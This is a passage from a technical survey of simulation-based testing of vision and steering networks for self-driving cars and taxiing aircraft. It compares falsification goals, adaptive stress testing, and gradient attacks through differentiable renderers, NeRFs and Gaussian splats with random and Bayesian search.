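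The optimiser chose those 600 patterns because similar earlier ones had worked, and many probably differ only slightly. The 95.2% therefore does not mean that most painted lines cause a crash.

Boloor and colleagues also tried a different objective, which was to make the car take a wrong route through a junction without a collision or lane violation. They minimised the difference between its steering and the steering of a car instructed to take that route. For four of the six possible route changes, between 14% and 26% of runs succeeded. Only 1.4% of runs made a right-turning car turn left, and none made a straight-driving car turn left.

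### Any failure, the worst failure or the likeliest one

A search needs a goal as well as a method, and papers often run several goals together. Falsification asks only for some p with ρ(p) < 0 and can stop at the first. A search that goes on minimising ρ after that is looking for the most severe failure. The most likely failure is the p with the highest probability among those where ρ(p) < 0, which requires a probability distribution over scenes. Consider three invented failures:

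| Scene | ρ | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun, dry road | −0.1 | 1 drive in 100 |
| Low sun, wet road | −0.6 | 1 drive in 2,000 |
| Low sun, flooded road, dazzling headlights | −1.4 | 1 drive in a million |

Falsification may return any of these failures. Minimising ρ leads to the one on the flooded road, which few drivers will ever encounter, but an engineer deciding what to repair first would probably want to know about the one on the dry road.

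Corso and colleagues give a score for the search to minimise. It equals ρ for a scene that passes and minus the scene's probability for one that fails, so the search moves first towards failure and then towards more common failures. A simpler version subtracts a multiple of the probability from ρ for every scene, but the tester has to choose the multiple, and a large one can favour ordinary scenes that pass.

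None of these goals yields the failure rate A, because a search for failures favours scenes that fail. Its results can still give an estimate if each failure is weighted by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the intended distribution divided by its probability under the search distribution. This only works if the search can reach every kind of failure, but falsifiers tend to converge on one kind, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) recommends estimating the failure probability from the start, because the failures found along the way also provide an example of a failure and a candidate for the most likely one.

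### Adaptive stress testing on a taxiing aircraft

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied it to the same task as TaxiNet. A small network of their own kept a simulated Cessna near a centreline, using one wing-camera picture per second, shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was never much more than a metre off the line after 20 seconds. They counted a deviation of more than 10 metres as a failure.

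The search changes pixels rather than scene parameters. Every second, Monte Carlo tree search picks a number δ, and a verification program finds the change of at most |δ| per pixel that turns the rudder command furthest in the direction set by δ's sign. The search therefore chooses one number per step instead of 128 pixel values. The verifier uses the network's weights, so only the simulator is a black box. The tree search builds a tree of δ sequences, returns most often to branches that have scored well, and occasionally tries branches it has rarely visited.

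The likelihood enters through the reward. Each step adds log p(δ), where p is a normal distribution around zero, so large disturbances cost more. A run that ends without failure gets a heavy penalty that grows with the distance from failure. The published figures match a standard deviation of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which makes the cost of a step

0.92 + ½·(δ/0.01)²

Eleven steps at 0.040 add up to 98.1, and 26 steps at 0.028 add up to 125.8. By this measure, a short burst of strong disturbances is more likely than a long run of weak ones.

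With δ limited to 0.027, the search found no failure. At 0.040, pushing left at every step was enough to drive the aircraft off. At 0.035, that was not enough, but the search found a 21-step failure in which the aircraft turned right and then sharply left. It crossed the centreline in the gap between two painted dashes. When the team replayed the disturbances from other starting points, only the runs that crossed in such a gap reached the edge.

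The baseline replaced the verifier with 5,000 random disturbances per step and kept the most effective one, which took about as long as running the verifier. With this baseline, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres. This is good evidence for computing the disturbance instead of sampling it, but it doesn't test the tree search, which was the same in both cases.

Two results weaken the claim that the search found the most likely failure. With δ restricted to ±0.035, it found a sequence with a log-likelihood of −147.9. When four smaller values were also allowed, it returned a less likely 46-step sequence, at −249.5, even though the first sequence was still available. The likelihood also depends only on the size of the largest pixel change, so a pattern computed to mislead the network gets the same likelihood as harmless noise of the same size, although 5,000 random draws per step never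 produced anything comparable.

### Passing the harder case and failing the easier one

Testers often save runs by trying only the hardest settings, such as the shortest gap or the heaviest rain. Some search algorithms also favour extreme values. Corso and colleagues describe one such algorithm, Las Vegas tree search, which assumes that these values cause more failures. Skipping the easier settings is sound only if a system that passes a hard case also passes every easier one, a property that Li and colleagues call rationality.

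They tested it on eight openly available autopilots, four built from separate modules and four end-to-end networks. In each test, the car approaches a point where its route meets the route of a vehicle with priority. That vehicle approaches at the speed limit from a distance x_a, and a third vehicle is stopped a distance x_f beyond the meeting point. Increasing either distance makes the case easier, because every manoeuvre that was safe before remains safe.

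Five of the eight passed a case and then crashed or broke a safety rule in an easier one.

| Autopilot | Situation | Share of test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo (modular) | Lane change | 3.9% |
| InterFuser | Merge, lane change | 1.7%, 3.8% |
| MILE | Junction with traffic lights | 7.3% |
| Transfuser | Merge | 4.2% |
| LMDrive | Merge | 4.9% |

These figures leave out a more common failure, which occurs near the point where an autopilot switches from waiting to going. The car waits and passes the test when the other vehicle is very close, but when that vehicle is a little further away, the car tries to go first, misjudges the time it needs and fails. All eight autopilots did this in at least one situation, in up to 71.5% of test cases. A tester who only set x_a to its minimum would have missed this failure, because the car waits safely there.

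Similarly, passing a braking test from 30 metres per second does not guarantee a safe stop from 27.5. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 than it did after slowing to 27.5 from 30.

Systems other than these autopilots also fail in the middle of a range. The worst rotations for the painted lines were between 90° and 115°, in a range of 0° to 180°. TaxiNet's worst starting positions were partway along the runway, near the crossing. Testing only the ends of each range would have missed both problems. With six parameters, testing every combination of lowest and highest values takes only 64 runs, but it includes no values in between.

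Extreme settings can also produce crashes that no driver could avoid. Li and colleagues cite a manual review of 192 accidents generated by the tool AV-Fuzzer, in which reviewers attributed 151 to the other vehicles. A tester who looks only at the extremes can therefore reject a car for accidents it did not cause and still miss failures at intermediate settings. Spreading some of the runs evenly through the interior, for example with a Halton sequence, helps catch those failures but does not prevent the tester from blaming the car for unavoidable crashes.

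## Gradients through a renderer

Random sampling, the cross-entropy method and Bayesian optimisation get one score from each simulated run. A differentiable renderer also gives the rate at which each pixel value changes with each scene parameter. Combining these rates with the network's gradient shows which way to move the sun or a parked car to make the steering worse, without trying the alternatives one by one.

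### From pixels to parameters

Let L be the quantity that the search tries to raise, for example the steering angle f(R(p)). Its gradient with respect to the pixel values is ∇ₓL. The renderer's derivative J_R(p) is a table with a row for each pixel value and a column for each parameter. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the scene parameters is

∇ₚL = J_R(p)ᵀ ∇ₓL

The column for the hour, for instance, lists how much each pixel value changes when the hour increases slightly. The effect of the hour on L is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the network's sensitivity to that pixel value. The search then moves p a short way along ∇ₚL, brings any parameter that has left its range back into range, and renders again.

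Multiplying the pixel gradient by J_R(p)ᵀ discards every part of it that no available change to the scene can produce. An image of 66 by 200 pixels in three colours has 39,600 values, so a pixel attack can change it in 39,600 independent directions, while six scene parameters allow at most six. Pixel attacks often rely on speckled patterns, which changes to the scene mostly cannot produce. Moving the sun, for example, cannot brighten one pixel and darken the next across the whole image.

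### A network that ignores brightness

Suppose a linear steering network has 39,600 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of its weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01, and its output is in degrees. A sign step of one grey level, or 1/255 per input, moves the output by

39,600 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.55

Brightening every pixel by the same amount does not change the output, because the positive and negative weights cancel. If brightness is the only scene parameter, J_R is a column of ones and ∇ₚL is exactly zero.

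A second network has 39,600 weights of +0.0001. The same kind of attack moves its output by only 0.016°, but brightening the image by 0.2 moves it by 0.79°. The first network is a hundred times more sensitive to pixel attacks, yet only the second reacts to brightness. A network that is more sensitive to pixel attacks can therefore be less sensitive to scene changes.

They are still related, because in a linear network no scene change can move the output further than the best pixel attack with the same limit on the change to each pixel value. But scene changes usually alter pixel values by much more than a pixel attack's budget allows. If a shadow darkens 10,000 inputs of the first network by 0.1, and 6,000 of them have positive weights, the output moves by 2°. The shadow is poorly matched to the weights, but it moves the output further than the pixel attack did because it changes each value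 by about 25 grey levels instead of one.

### Changing the light and the shape of objects

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, used the chain rule to attack networks that name the object in an image. They described the light around an object with 147 numbers, 49 for each colour. Each number weights a spherical harmonic, a smooth pattern on a sphere, which largely rules out unnaturally speckled light. They also changed the shape of objects by moving the corners of the small triangles that make up their surfaces. Each object had more than 10,000 of these corners.

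An attack usually took a few seconds and fewer than ten steps. The classifier labeled a slightly reshaped banana a "slug" with 91% confidence. The picture still looked fairly natural even when pixel values changed by as much as 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the pixels directly by that much would make it look unnatural.

When the team limited the light to natural skies, which have only three parameters, they still found failures, but less easily. This fits the chain rule, since three columns keep much less of the pixel gradient than 147 do. A tester who varies the hour and the weather is closer to the three-parameter case.

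Changing the light also worked better than changing the shape across viewpoints, which matters because a car sees an object from different viewpoints as it approaches. Lighting designed for a single view fooled the network on 29.4% of unseen views, and lighting designed for five views fooled it on 64.2%. For shapes, the figures were 0.6% and 3.6%.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether training on their rendered failures improves accuracy on real photographs. They trained networks on a standard image collection, with or without 100 extra rendered images, and tested them on 500 photographs of oranges under projected light patterns. Accuracy was 4.6% without the extra images, 40.4% with randomly lit ones and 65.8% with adversarially lit ones. Randomly lit images accounted for more than half of the gain, and choosing the lighting by gradient search added the other 25 percentage points. The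 test was narrow, covering only oranges in a laboratory, but it used a real camera.

### Semantic counterexamples

Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, adapted three standard pixel attacks to scene parameters. They rendered objects from 12 classes, such as cars, buses and benches, and used the attacks to rotate the view and move the corners of the object's surface. For comparison, they sampled five rotations of each object, either randomly or with a Halton sequence, and kept the most damaging one. The table gives the share of images that each of two networks still classified correctly.

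| Images | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack, which penalises large changes | 48.5% | 69.7% |
| Iterated sign attack | 52.9% | 46.8% |
| Gradient steps with projection | 65.7% | 61.2% |
| Worst of 5 random rotations, up to 43° | 58.2% | 52.0% |
| Worst of 5 Halton rotations, up to 43° | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| Worst of 5 Halton rotations, up to 17° | 75.7% | 79.3% |

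Halton sampling over the wide range degraded both networks' performance the most. Jain and colleagues write that the sign attack was strongest on ResNet-50, but their table shows otherwise. They call sampling inefficient because it takes five trials to get one useful image, but their gradient attacks also took five steps, each of which needed a backward pass as well as a rendering. On VGG-16, five sign steps of 0.15 radians could cover the same 43°. A rotation has at most three angles, and a few evenly spread trials can beat a local search in a space that small.

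The choice of parameters mattered more than the choice of attack. Changing the lighting had no effect on accuracy, in contrast to Liu and colleagues' result. The two teams used different renderers and networks and may have let the lighting vary in different ways, so a claim that a network is "robust to lighting" is hard to interpret without a list of the lighting parameters.

In a separate test on street scenes, Jain and colleagues attacked a network that detects cars. Its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, started at 99.4. Changing any one parameter left the score at 98.2 or above, but moving and rotating the cars together lowered it to 82, and reshaping them as well lowered it to 65.9.

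Retraining on the counterexamples raised VGG-16's accuracy on them to between 91% and 96%, but new attacks on the retrained networks reduced its accuracy to between 80% and 92%. For ResNet-50, accuracy under new attacks was between 33% and 86%, so accuracy on the old counterexamples can greatly overstate how much retraining helped.

### What the field has attacked

*RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 28 works related to attacks through differentiable rendering. Fifteen changed the texture of objects, seven changed their geometry, and five changed their pose. The pose group includes Alcorn and colleagues' study of classifiers that fail on objects in unusual poses. Only two works changed the lighting, and one changed the camera. The survey attributes the shortage of lighting studies to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene.

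Most of the attacks target classifiers and object detectors, so there is little direct evidence about steering. The emphasis on texture also limits what we can learn about scene parameters. A texture belongs to an object in the scene, but it may consist of thousands or millions of colour values, none of which has a clear meaning on its own. Searching over a texture is therefore much closer to a pixel attack than to varying the time of day.

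### Edges, shadows and cloud types

The chain rule requires the image to change smoothly with p, but in ordinary rendering it often doesn't. *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) explains that a standard renderer finds the nearest triangle at each pixel and then computes that triangle's colour. The colour calculation has a derivative, but the choice of triangle is discrete.

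If a white van in front of a black wall moves slightly, a pixel in the middle of its side stays white and a pixel on the wall stays black. The derivative of every pixel with respect to the van's position is zero, so a gradient search would leave the van where it is, although moving it further would change the picture.

Averaging the colour over the area of a pixel solves this in principle. If the van covers a share u of a pixel, the pixel's brightness is u, and it changes smoothly as the edge crosses. The difficulty is computing that change for every edge in a complicated scene. Kato and colleagues describe several remedies:

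- One family of renderers keeps the sharp image but estimates the missing derivatives from neighbouring pixels, so the gradient is only approximate.
- The Soft Rasterizer blurs the edges of triangles and blends those that overlap. The derivative then exists, but it belongs to a blurrier picture.
- Edge sampling, the method in the renderer Redner that Jain and colleagues used, looks for the edges and samples along them. It is slow, and its gradient estimates are noisy.

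Liu and colleagues ignored changes in what is visible. They calculated the shape gradient from the tilt of each triangle, which determines how much light it reflects. This is enough to find dents to make in a banana's surface, but sliding a parked van sideways tilts none of its triangles, so the same formula would give a gradient of zero for the van's position.

Sharp shadows cause the same problem, because a shadow's edge marks where an object starts to block the light. A renderer that differentiates colours but not shadow edges would miss how the aircraft's moving shadow affects TaxiNet.

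Cloud type has no derivative because it is chosen from a list of six types, with no values between them. The tester can run a separate gradient search for each type, or use a learned renderer that represents weather by continuous numbers, although the intermediate values may not correspond to any real sky.

### Replacing the missing derivative

*UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) lists CARLA and AirSim among the simulators that provide no derivatives. Differentiable renderers such as Mitsuba lack complex weather and moving traffic.

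Finite differences need only the ordinary simulator. The tester raises one parameter by a small amount h, runs the scene again and divides the change in L by h. For TaxiNet's five continuous parameters, one gradient would take six runs, or three minutes of simulated taxiing. The method can also register a moving edge if h is large enough to shift the edge noticeably. Rounding to whole grey levels can hide the change if h is too small, while too large an h misses any variation in L between the two parameter values. A texture with millions of values would need millions of runs, which rules the method out.

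A second renderer can supply the gradient instead. *Exploring the Physical World Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023) pairs CARLA with a neural renderer that redraws the car from the same camera position. UNDREAM similarly links the game engine Unreal to Mitsuba. Unreal draws the full scene, the attacked network produces its gradient with respect to that image, and Mitsuba carries the gradient back to the texture of one object. Unreal then uses the new texture in the next step.

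In Phute and colleagues' demonstration, this lowered a network's classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5% and its detection score from 100% to 6.9%. Because they set no limit on how far the texture could change, these figures show that the link between the two programs works but are weak evidence of how robust the network is. Earlier teams obtained gradients by pasting simple shapes onto finished CARLA frames.

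### A steering network in a reconstructed scene

A third substitute learns the whole scene from photographs. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the best-known method, the neural radiance field (NeRF), a function that gives a colour and a density for every point in space. To draw a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera and blends the colours along it:

pixel colour = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

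Here cᵢ is the colour at the i-th point on the ray. Its weight wᵢ grows with the density at that point and shrinks with the density in front of it. The derivative of the pixel with respect to cᵢ is wᵢ. Because density can rise gradually, the scene need not contain hard edges.

Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, used a NeRF to attack a steering network based on Nvidia's 2016 design. They fitted the NeRF to 1,800 images of a CARLA junction, added two small cars and three fire hydrants, and searched for colours that would make the vehicle leave its route. A single hydrant could have about five million colour values.

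The search worked in closed loop, simulating a complete drive and then passing the gradient backwards from frame to frame. The team left out the gradient term for how the car's changed position affects the next camera image, because including it made the objective too jagged to be useful. They then put the coloured objects into CARLA itself. The table gives the distance from the road centre, summed over the drive, for random search and gradient search with 50 evaluations each.

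| Route | No attack, CARLA | Random, NeRF | Gradient, NeRF | Random, CARLA | Gradient, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1,166 | 1,132 | 2,347 | 1,193 | 1,702 |
| Right turn | 1,315 | 2,084 | 4,105 | 1,476 | 2,101 |
| Left turn | 1,448 | 1,460 | 4,125 | 1,158 | 2,240 |

Gradients clearly helped, but 50 random draws are a weak baseline in a space of millions of colours, where each draw is much like any other coloured noise. Between 28% and 45% of the extra deviation from the undisturbed drive remained after the move from the NeRF to CARLA. The rest depended on details of the reconstruction.

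The team also tried the attack on a small robot car on an indoor track. When a computer inserted the pattern into the camera feed, the total deviation rose from 48 to 248. When a monitor beside the track displayed the pattern, the deviation averaged only 76, with a standard deviation of 48, and the car occasionally left the track.

Results were much less favourable when the search could also move the objects. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues found the objective "extremely non-smooth" in the objects' positions, so they took ten gradient steps from each of five random starts. In the NeRF, this beat random search alone by only 3% to 9%. They had already retrained the steering network on the earlier colour attacks, which probably explains part of the drop. Even so, gradients helped little with object position, which is the kind of parameter a Scenic program varies.

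### Gaussian splats in 2025 and 2026

Newer reconstructions often use Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from very many soft, coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity, and gradients can be computed for all of these.

Closed-loop testing already uses reconstructed scenes. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes adapting openpilot, a production driver-assistance system, for a contest in Nvidia's AlpaSim, which is built on such reconstructions. Before closed-loop training, sideways failures outnumbered front collisions by 2.5 to 3.8 times, so steering was the main weakness. *DecoupleGS* (2026) reports tests of the driving network UniAD in splatted scenes of increasing difficulty. UniAD's four scores each fell by 64% to 73% from the easy scenes to the extreme ones.

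Most gradient attacks from these years target detectors. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) placed a splatted traffic cone at 919 positions in 436 recorded driving scenes and recoloured it so that three detectors would fail to detect it. One detector stores information from earlier frames, so they sent gradients back through that memory to all the earlier views of the cone. They also changed the cone's shape to affect the laser scanner. That part of the process includes discrete operations, so they chose the shape by testing a fixed list of candidates.

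A splatted scene normally stores colours as the camera recorded them, including the light and shadows at the time. It therefore provides derivatives with respect to an object's paint, but not the time of day. *R-PGA* (2026) designs vehicle camouflage using splats that can be relit, and a similar model could provide gradients with respect to lighting for steering tests.

An attack can target the scene file itself. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies projected gradient descent directly to the properties of the blobs. It also uses the fact that a blob's colour can vary with viewing direction to hide a texture that appears only from certain angles. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) describes an attack of this kind that needs no access to the network under test and targets vehicles seen from above and stop signs seen from the road. Some of its scenes came from public online collections, where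 a tester might also look for material.

A gradient search can also hit the same weakness by accident. If it may change every property of every blob, it can produce a surface that no one could paint, and the resulting failure comes more from the file format than from anything that could appear on a road. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues removed the dependence on viewing direction from their objects to keep views consistent. Cui and colleagues kept that dependence fixed, along with the size, orientation and opacity of every blob, and limited how far colours and positions could move.

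## Experiments that compare gradient search with sampling and black-box search

Few experiments on steering networks compare search methods on the same set of allowed changes. One that comes close uses coloured rectangles painted on a road in the CARLA driving simulator. Most other comparisons use networks that classify objects or locate a runway. The results vary widely. Gradient search beat Bayesian optimisation with 35 parameters on the painted road, but with three parameters it did worse than ten random draws.

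### Painted rectangles in CARLA

Boloor and colleagues needed 1,000 simulated drives per search to find black lines that made a car crash. In *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) replaced most of those drives with edited recordings. They attacked the steering network supplied with CARLA, using patterns of one to five rectangles. Each rectangle has seven parameters (width, length, sideways offset, rotation and three colour values), so a pattern of five has 35.

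The program first records a drive on the clean road. For every frame, it works out which point of the painted area each pixel shows, and how the light and the camera change the colour of paint. It can then add a rectangle by blending:

new pixel = (1 − V)·old pixel + V·(C·colour + b)

V is the share of the pixel that the paint covers, and C and b describe the change of colour. This formula directly gives the derivative with respect to the paint's colour. The edges are harder to differentiate, as in other renderers, so for each shape parameter the program draws the pattern at two neighbouring values and multiplies the difference between the two pictures by the network's pixel gradient. This needs two extra pictures per parameter and frame, but no extra runs of the network.

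An edited recording continues along the original path even if the pattern would make the car swerve. In a real drive, the camera would then see the road from a new position, and the network would usually steer back. Yang and colleagues therefore recorded three drives: a normal one, one with random nudges to the left and one with random nudges to the right. To find a pattern that turns the car right, they maximised the change in steering over the normal and right-nudged drives together, so the pattern had to keep working after the car started to move right. They ran a separate search for the left and kept the stronger pattern.

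The preparation took 61 simulator runs: 3 to record the drives, 36 to locate the painted area in each frame and 22 to measure colours. The search then took 1,000 gradient steps, split over four random starts, without calling the simulator again. Preparation and search together took at most 2.5 hours per scenario. Bayesian optimisation needed 1,000 simulator runs and took 7 to 25 hours.

The team tested both methods on 40 scenarios (16 straight roads, 12 left turns and 12 right turns). They put the finished patterns into CARLA, added other cars and pedestrians, and ran each scenario ten times. The penalty is 2 points for a lane violation, 6 for hitting a vehicle or a fixed object, and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. The table gives the average penalty for each method and for a version of the gradient search that used only the normal drive.

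| Rectangles | Parameters | Bayesian optimisation | Gradient, one drive | Gradient, three drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, always black | 4 | 3.85 | 3.80 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 7 | 4.30 | 4.18 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 14 | 4.55 | 3.86 | 5.16 |
| 3 | 21 | 4.53 | 3.79 | 6.04 |
| 4 | 28 | 3.79 | 5.04 | 6.35 |
| 5 | 35 | 4.73 | 4.17 | 6.65 |

With three drives, the gradient search did best in every row, and its lead was largest with four and five rectangles. Bayesian optimisation hardly benefited from extra rectangles. Two identical rectangles on top of each other look like one, so patterns with more rectangles include all those with fewer, and adding rectangles could not make a perfect search do worse on its own objective. Bayesian optimisation evidently searched the larger space poorly, perhaps partly because of model settings that later work improved for problems with many parameters.

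In the column for one drive, which excludes the nudged recordings, the gradient search caused lower penalties than Bayesian optimisation in five of the six rows, although it still pushed the car further from its normal path on average. The gradient search's lead in penalties therefore did not come from gradients alone. The search also needed a reasonable approximation of how the car would react, whereas Bayesian optimisation observed the reaction directly in simulated drives.

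Both methods used the same objective, the absolute value of the summed differences in steering angle, but it probably worked better for the gradient search. In a real drive, the car's corrections cancel much of this sum, as Boloor and colleagues had found on straight roads. Much less cancels in a fixed recording, where the car never corrects itself. The penalties fit this explanation. With five rectangles, Bayesian optimisation scored 1.69 on straight roads against 4.86 for the gradient search, and those 16 roads account for about two thirds of the overall gap. On left turns, Bayesian optimisation scored higher with one rectangle (5.53 against 4.79) and with four (5.00 against 4.55).

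A cleaner experiment would run Bayesian optimisation or random sampling on the same edited recordings. Each trial would then need only a few network runs instead of a full simulation, and any remaining difference would come from the gradient. The existing experiment is strong evidence for the combination of an approximate image model, nudged drives and gradients, but weaker evidence for the gradients themselves. The patterns found with the approximate images also worked in CARLA itself, including in weather that the search had not used. At sunset, five rectangles scored 4.37, against 2.67 for Bayesian optimisation.

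### Rotations, shifts and camera roll

With very few parameters, a tester can try nearly every combination of values and measure how close each search comes to the true worst case. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) did this with image classifiers in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. Their three parameters were the rotation angle, up to 30°, and the horizontal and vertical shifts, each up to about 10% of the image size. A grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts has 775 points.

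The gradient search started from a random rotation and shift and took 200 steps of projected gradient descent, each 1% of a parameter's range. The sampling search drew ten random rotations and shifts and kept the worst. The table gives the share of images that a standard network still classified correctly. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

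| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random draw | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| All 775 grid points | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random draws beat 200 gradient steps on all three collections. A backward pass through a network takes about as long as a forward pass, so the 200 steps also took roughly as much computation as evaluating 400 grid points, or half the grid.

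On CIFAR-10, the gradient search did slightly worse than a single random draw, even though it started from one. A search that keeps the worst point it has visited should at least match its starting point, so this one may have returned its last point after stepping past a narrow peak. A better implementation would probably improve the result, but the improvement would have to be large to match ten random draws.

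Engstrom and colleagues explain the result by plotting the loss, which is the search objective, against rotation and shift. The plots have many local maxima, most of them low. Suppose the loss has ten equally wide peaks over the 60° range of rotation, and only one is high enough to change the label, which it does over a 4° stretch. Gradient search from a random start reaches that peak one time in ten. Otherwise it stops at a peak that leaves the label unchanged, and taking more steps doesn't help. A random draw lands in the 4° stretch one time in 15, so ten draws hit it about half the time. A grid with 2° spacing always hits it.

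The MNIST plot has fewer peaks, but large parts of it are flat. The gradient there is close to zero and gives the search no useful direction.

Pixel attacks have this problem to a lesser degree. In earlier work on pixel changes, searches from different starting points tended to reach similarly high losses. A plausible reason is that a pixel search can move in thousands of directions. At a point that is a peak along three of them, the loss may still increase along another, whereas a search with only three parameters would be stuck there.

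The shape of the loss also depends on the network. When Engstrom and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small pixel changes, gradient steps lowered its accuracy to 33.2%, much further than a single random draw (58.3%) but not as far as ten random draws (19.4%).

That training gave little protection against rotations and shifts. Under the full grid, the pixel-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 6.0% accuracy and the standard one 2.8%. On MNIST, the pixel-trained network did much worse than the standard one, with 1.2% accuracy against 26.0%. When the team combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

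The grid also shows a large gap between typical and worst-case behaviour. On CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 61% of images correctly after a random rotation and shift, but only 3% after the worst one. An image's label should stay the same when the picture shifts, whereas the correct steering angle may change.

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, found the same weakness in a system that helps an aircraft land by estimating its position. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. The team rotated each image by up to 30° either way, as if the aircraft were banking, and counted a position error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. They compared random search with an adaptive version of projected gradient descent and a global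 optimiser called GeoRobust on 100 images.

When only roll could change, the gradient search did no better than random search, and when contrast could change as well, it did worse. GeoRobust found the most failures at every range of roll. With roll limited to 10° and contrast to between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, the gradient search's median error stopped rising at about 500 metres, while GeoRobust's exceeded 1,000 metres within two seconds.

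GeoRobust builds on an algorithm called DIRECT, which divides the search range into boxes and tests the centre of each. Suppose the roll runs from −15° to 15° and the errors at −10°, 0° and 10° are 200, 60 and 450 metres. DIRECT splits the box around 10° into three and finds, say, 700 metres near 13°. If the error can change by at most L metres per degree, it is at most 700 + 1.7L in this small box and at most 200 + 5L in the large box around −10°. The large box could therefore contain the larger error if L exceeds 150. L is unknown, so DIRECT splits both boxes, which keeps the search from settling on the first peak it finds.

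Theau and Ducoffe attribute the failure of the gradient search to local maxima, but their set-up contains two other obstacles. First, the ordinary solver has no usable gradient, so they replaced it with a differentiable one during the gradient search. On the corners that the network detected, the replacement's median error was 6.8% of the distance, close to the original's 5.9%, but its average error was 58.6%, so it was sometimes far off. A search for extreme errors may well enter the region where the replacement is least reliable. Second, when the network misses the runway altogether, they assign a fixed error of 5,000 metres. A fixed value has no gradient, so a gradient search cannot move towards such failures, while a search that uses only scores registers them immediately.

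GeoRobust narrowed its search to less than 20% of the range within ten iterations. The paper overstates this result by describing the rest as mathematically safe. DIRECT postpones boxes that look unpromising and may return to them later, but it does not prove they contain no failure. Because there was only one parameter, testing 61 evenly spaced angles would have covered the range at 1° intervals and provided a useful baseline.

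*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) uses another search method that needs no gradients, an evolution strategy. It extends the set of changes to six parameters by adding shear and two scales. The strategy draws each new transformation near the worst one found so far. It multiplies its step size by 1.5 after an improvement and divides it by the fourth root of 1.5 after a failure. Four failures cancel one success, so the step size settles where about one try in five succeeds.

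### One gradient for many candidates

A tester can also use a gradient to avoid running the network on every candidate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, tested when this works. They used the linear approximation behind the sign step to estimate each changed image's error score from the gradient on the original image. For 28 candidates, the exact method runs the network 28 times, while the estimate needs one forward pass, one backward pass and 28 multiplications that take little compute.

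The team compared small distortions, which could alter every pixel value slightly, with natural transformations. The natural transformations were shifts, zooms, rotations, shearing, blur, and changes of brightness and contrast, much like the operations in DeepTest. On colour images, they had an average ℓ2 size of about 9 to 12 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.11 for the small distortions.

Wang and colleagues ranked the candidates by the exact score and by the estimate, and measured how well the two orders agreed. Identical orders score 1 on this measure and random orders about 0.52. For small distortions, the agreement was between 0.88 and 0.96. For natural transformations on colour images, it was between 0.55 and 0.61, little better than chance. Agreement on digits was in between, at 0.75 to 0.84, and the natural transformations applied to digits were also smaller.

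The team then used each ranking to guide a search. In each round, the program applies the most promising change, and the next round starts from the result. The table shows a network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The accuracy started at 67.7%.

| How the program picks a change | Natural, 1 round | Natural, 5 rounds | Small, 1 round | Small, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every candidate | 3.1% | 0.01% | 66.1% | 60.0% |
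| Linear estimate from the gradient | 47.6% | 13.3% | 40.3% | 3.0% |
| Largest difference in a middle layer | 7.3% | 0.8% | 67.7% | 67.6% |
| Neuron coverage | 13.7% | 4.5% | 67.8% | 67.7% |

The gradient was the worst of the four rules for natural transformations but by far the best for small distortions. It had an advantage in the small-distortion comparison because it gives the best linear step directly, while the other rules choose among 140 random distortions. It also has this advantage in practice, since nobody can list all the small distortions of an image.

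For large changes, the experiment tests only a single linear estimate. A gradient search that took small steps, rendering the image again and recalculating the gradient after each one, would get more accurate gradients but could still stop at a local maximum. If a tester already has a list of filtered images and enough compute, it is better to run the network on all of them.

The last two rows concern diversity, the idea behind the coverage term in DeepXplore. Wang and colleagues argue that a tester who wants wrong outputs should search for them directly. In this experiment, the direct score beat both diversity measures on natural transformations, and the diversity measures were almost useless on small distortions. Like Harel-Canada and colleagues' results, this counts against using coverage to guide a search for errors. Wang and colleagues accept that diversity matters for other purposes,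 such as checking whether a network treats some groups of people worse than others.

### What a gradient costs

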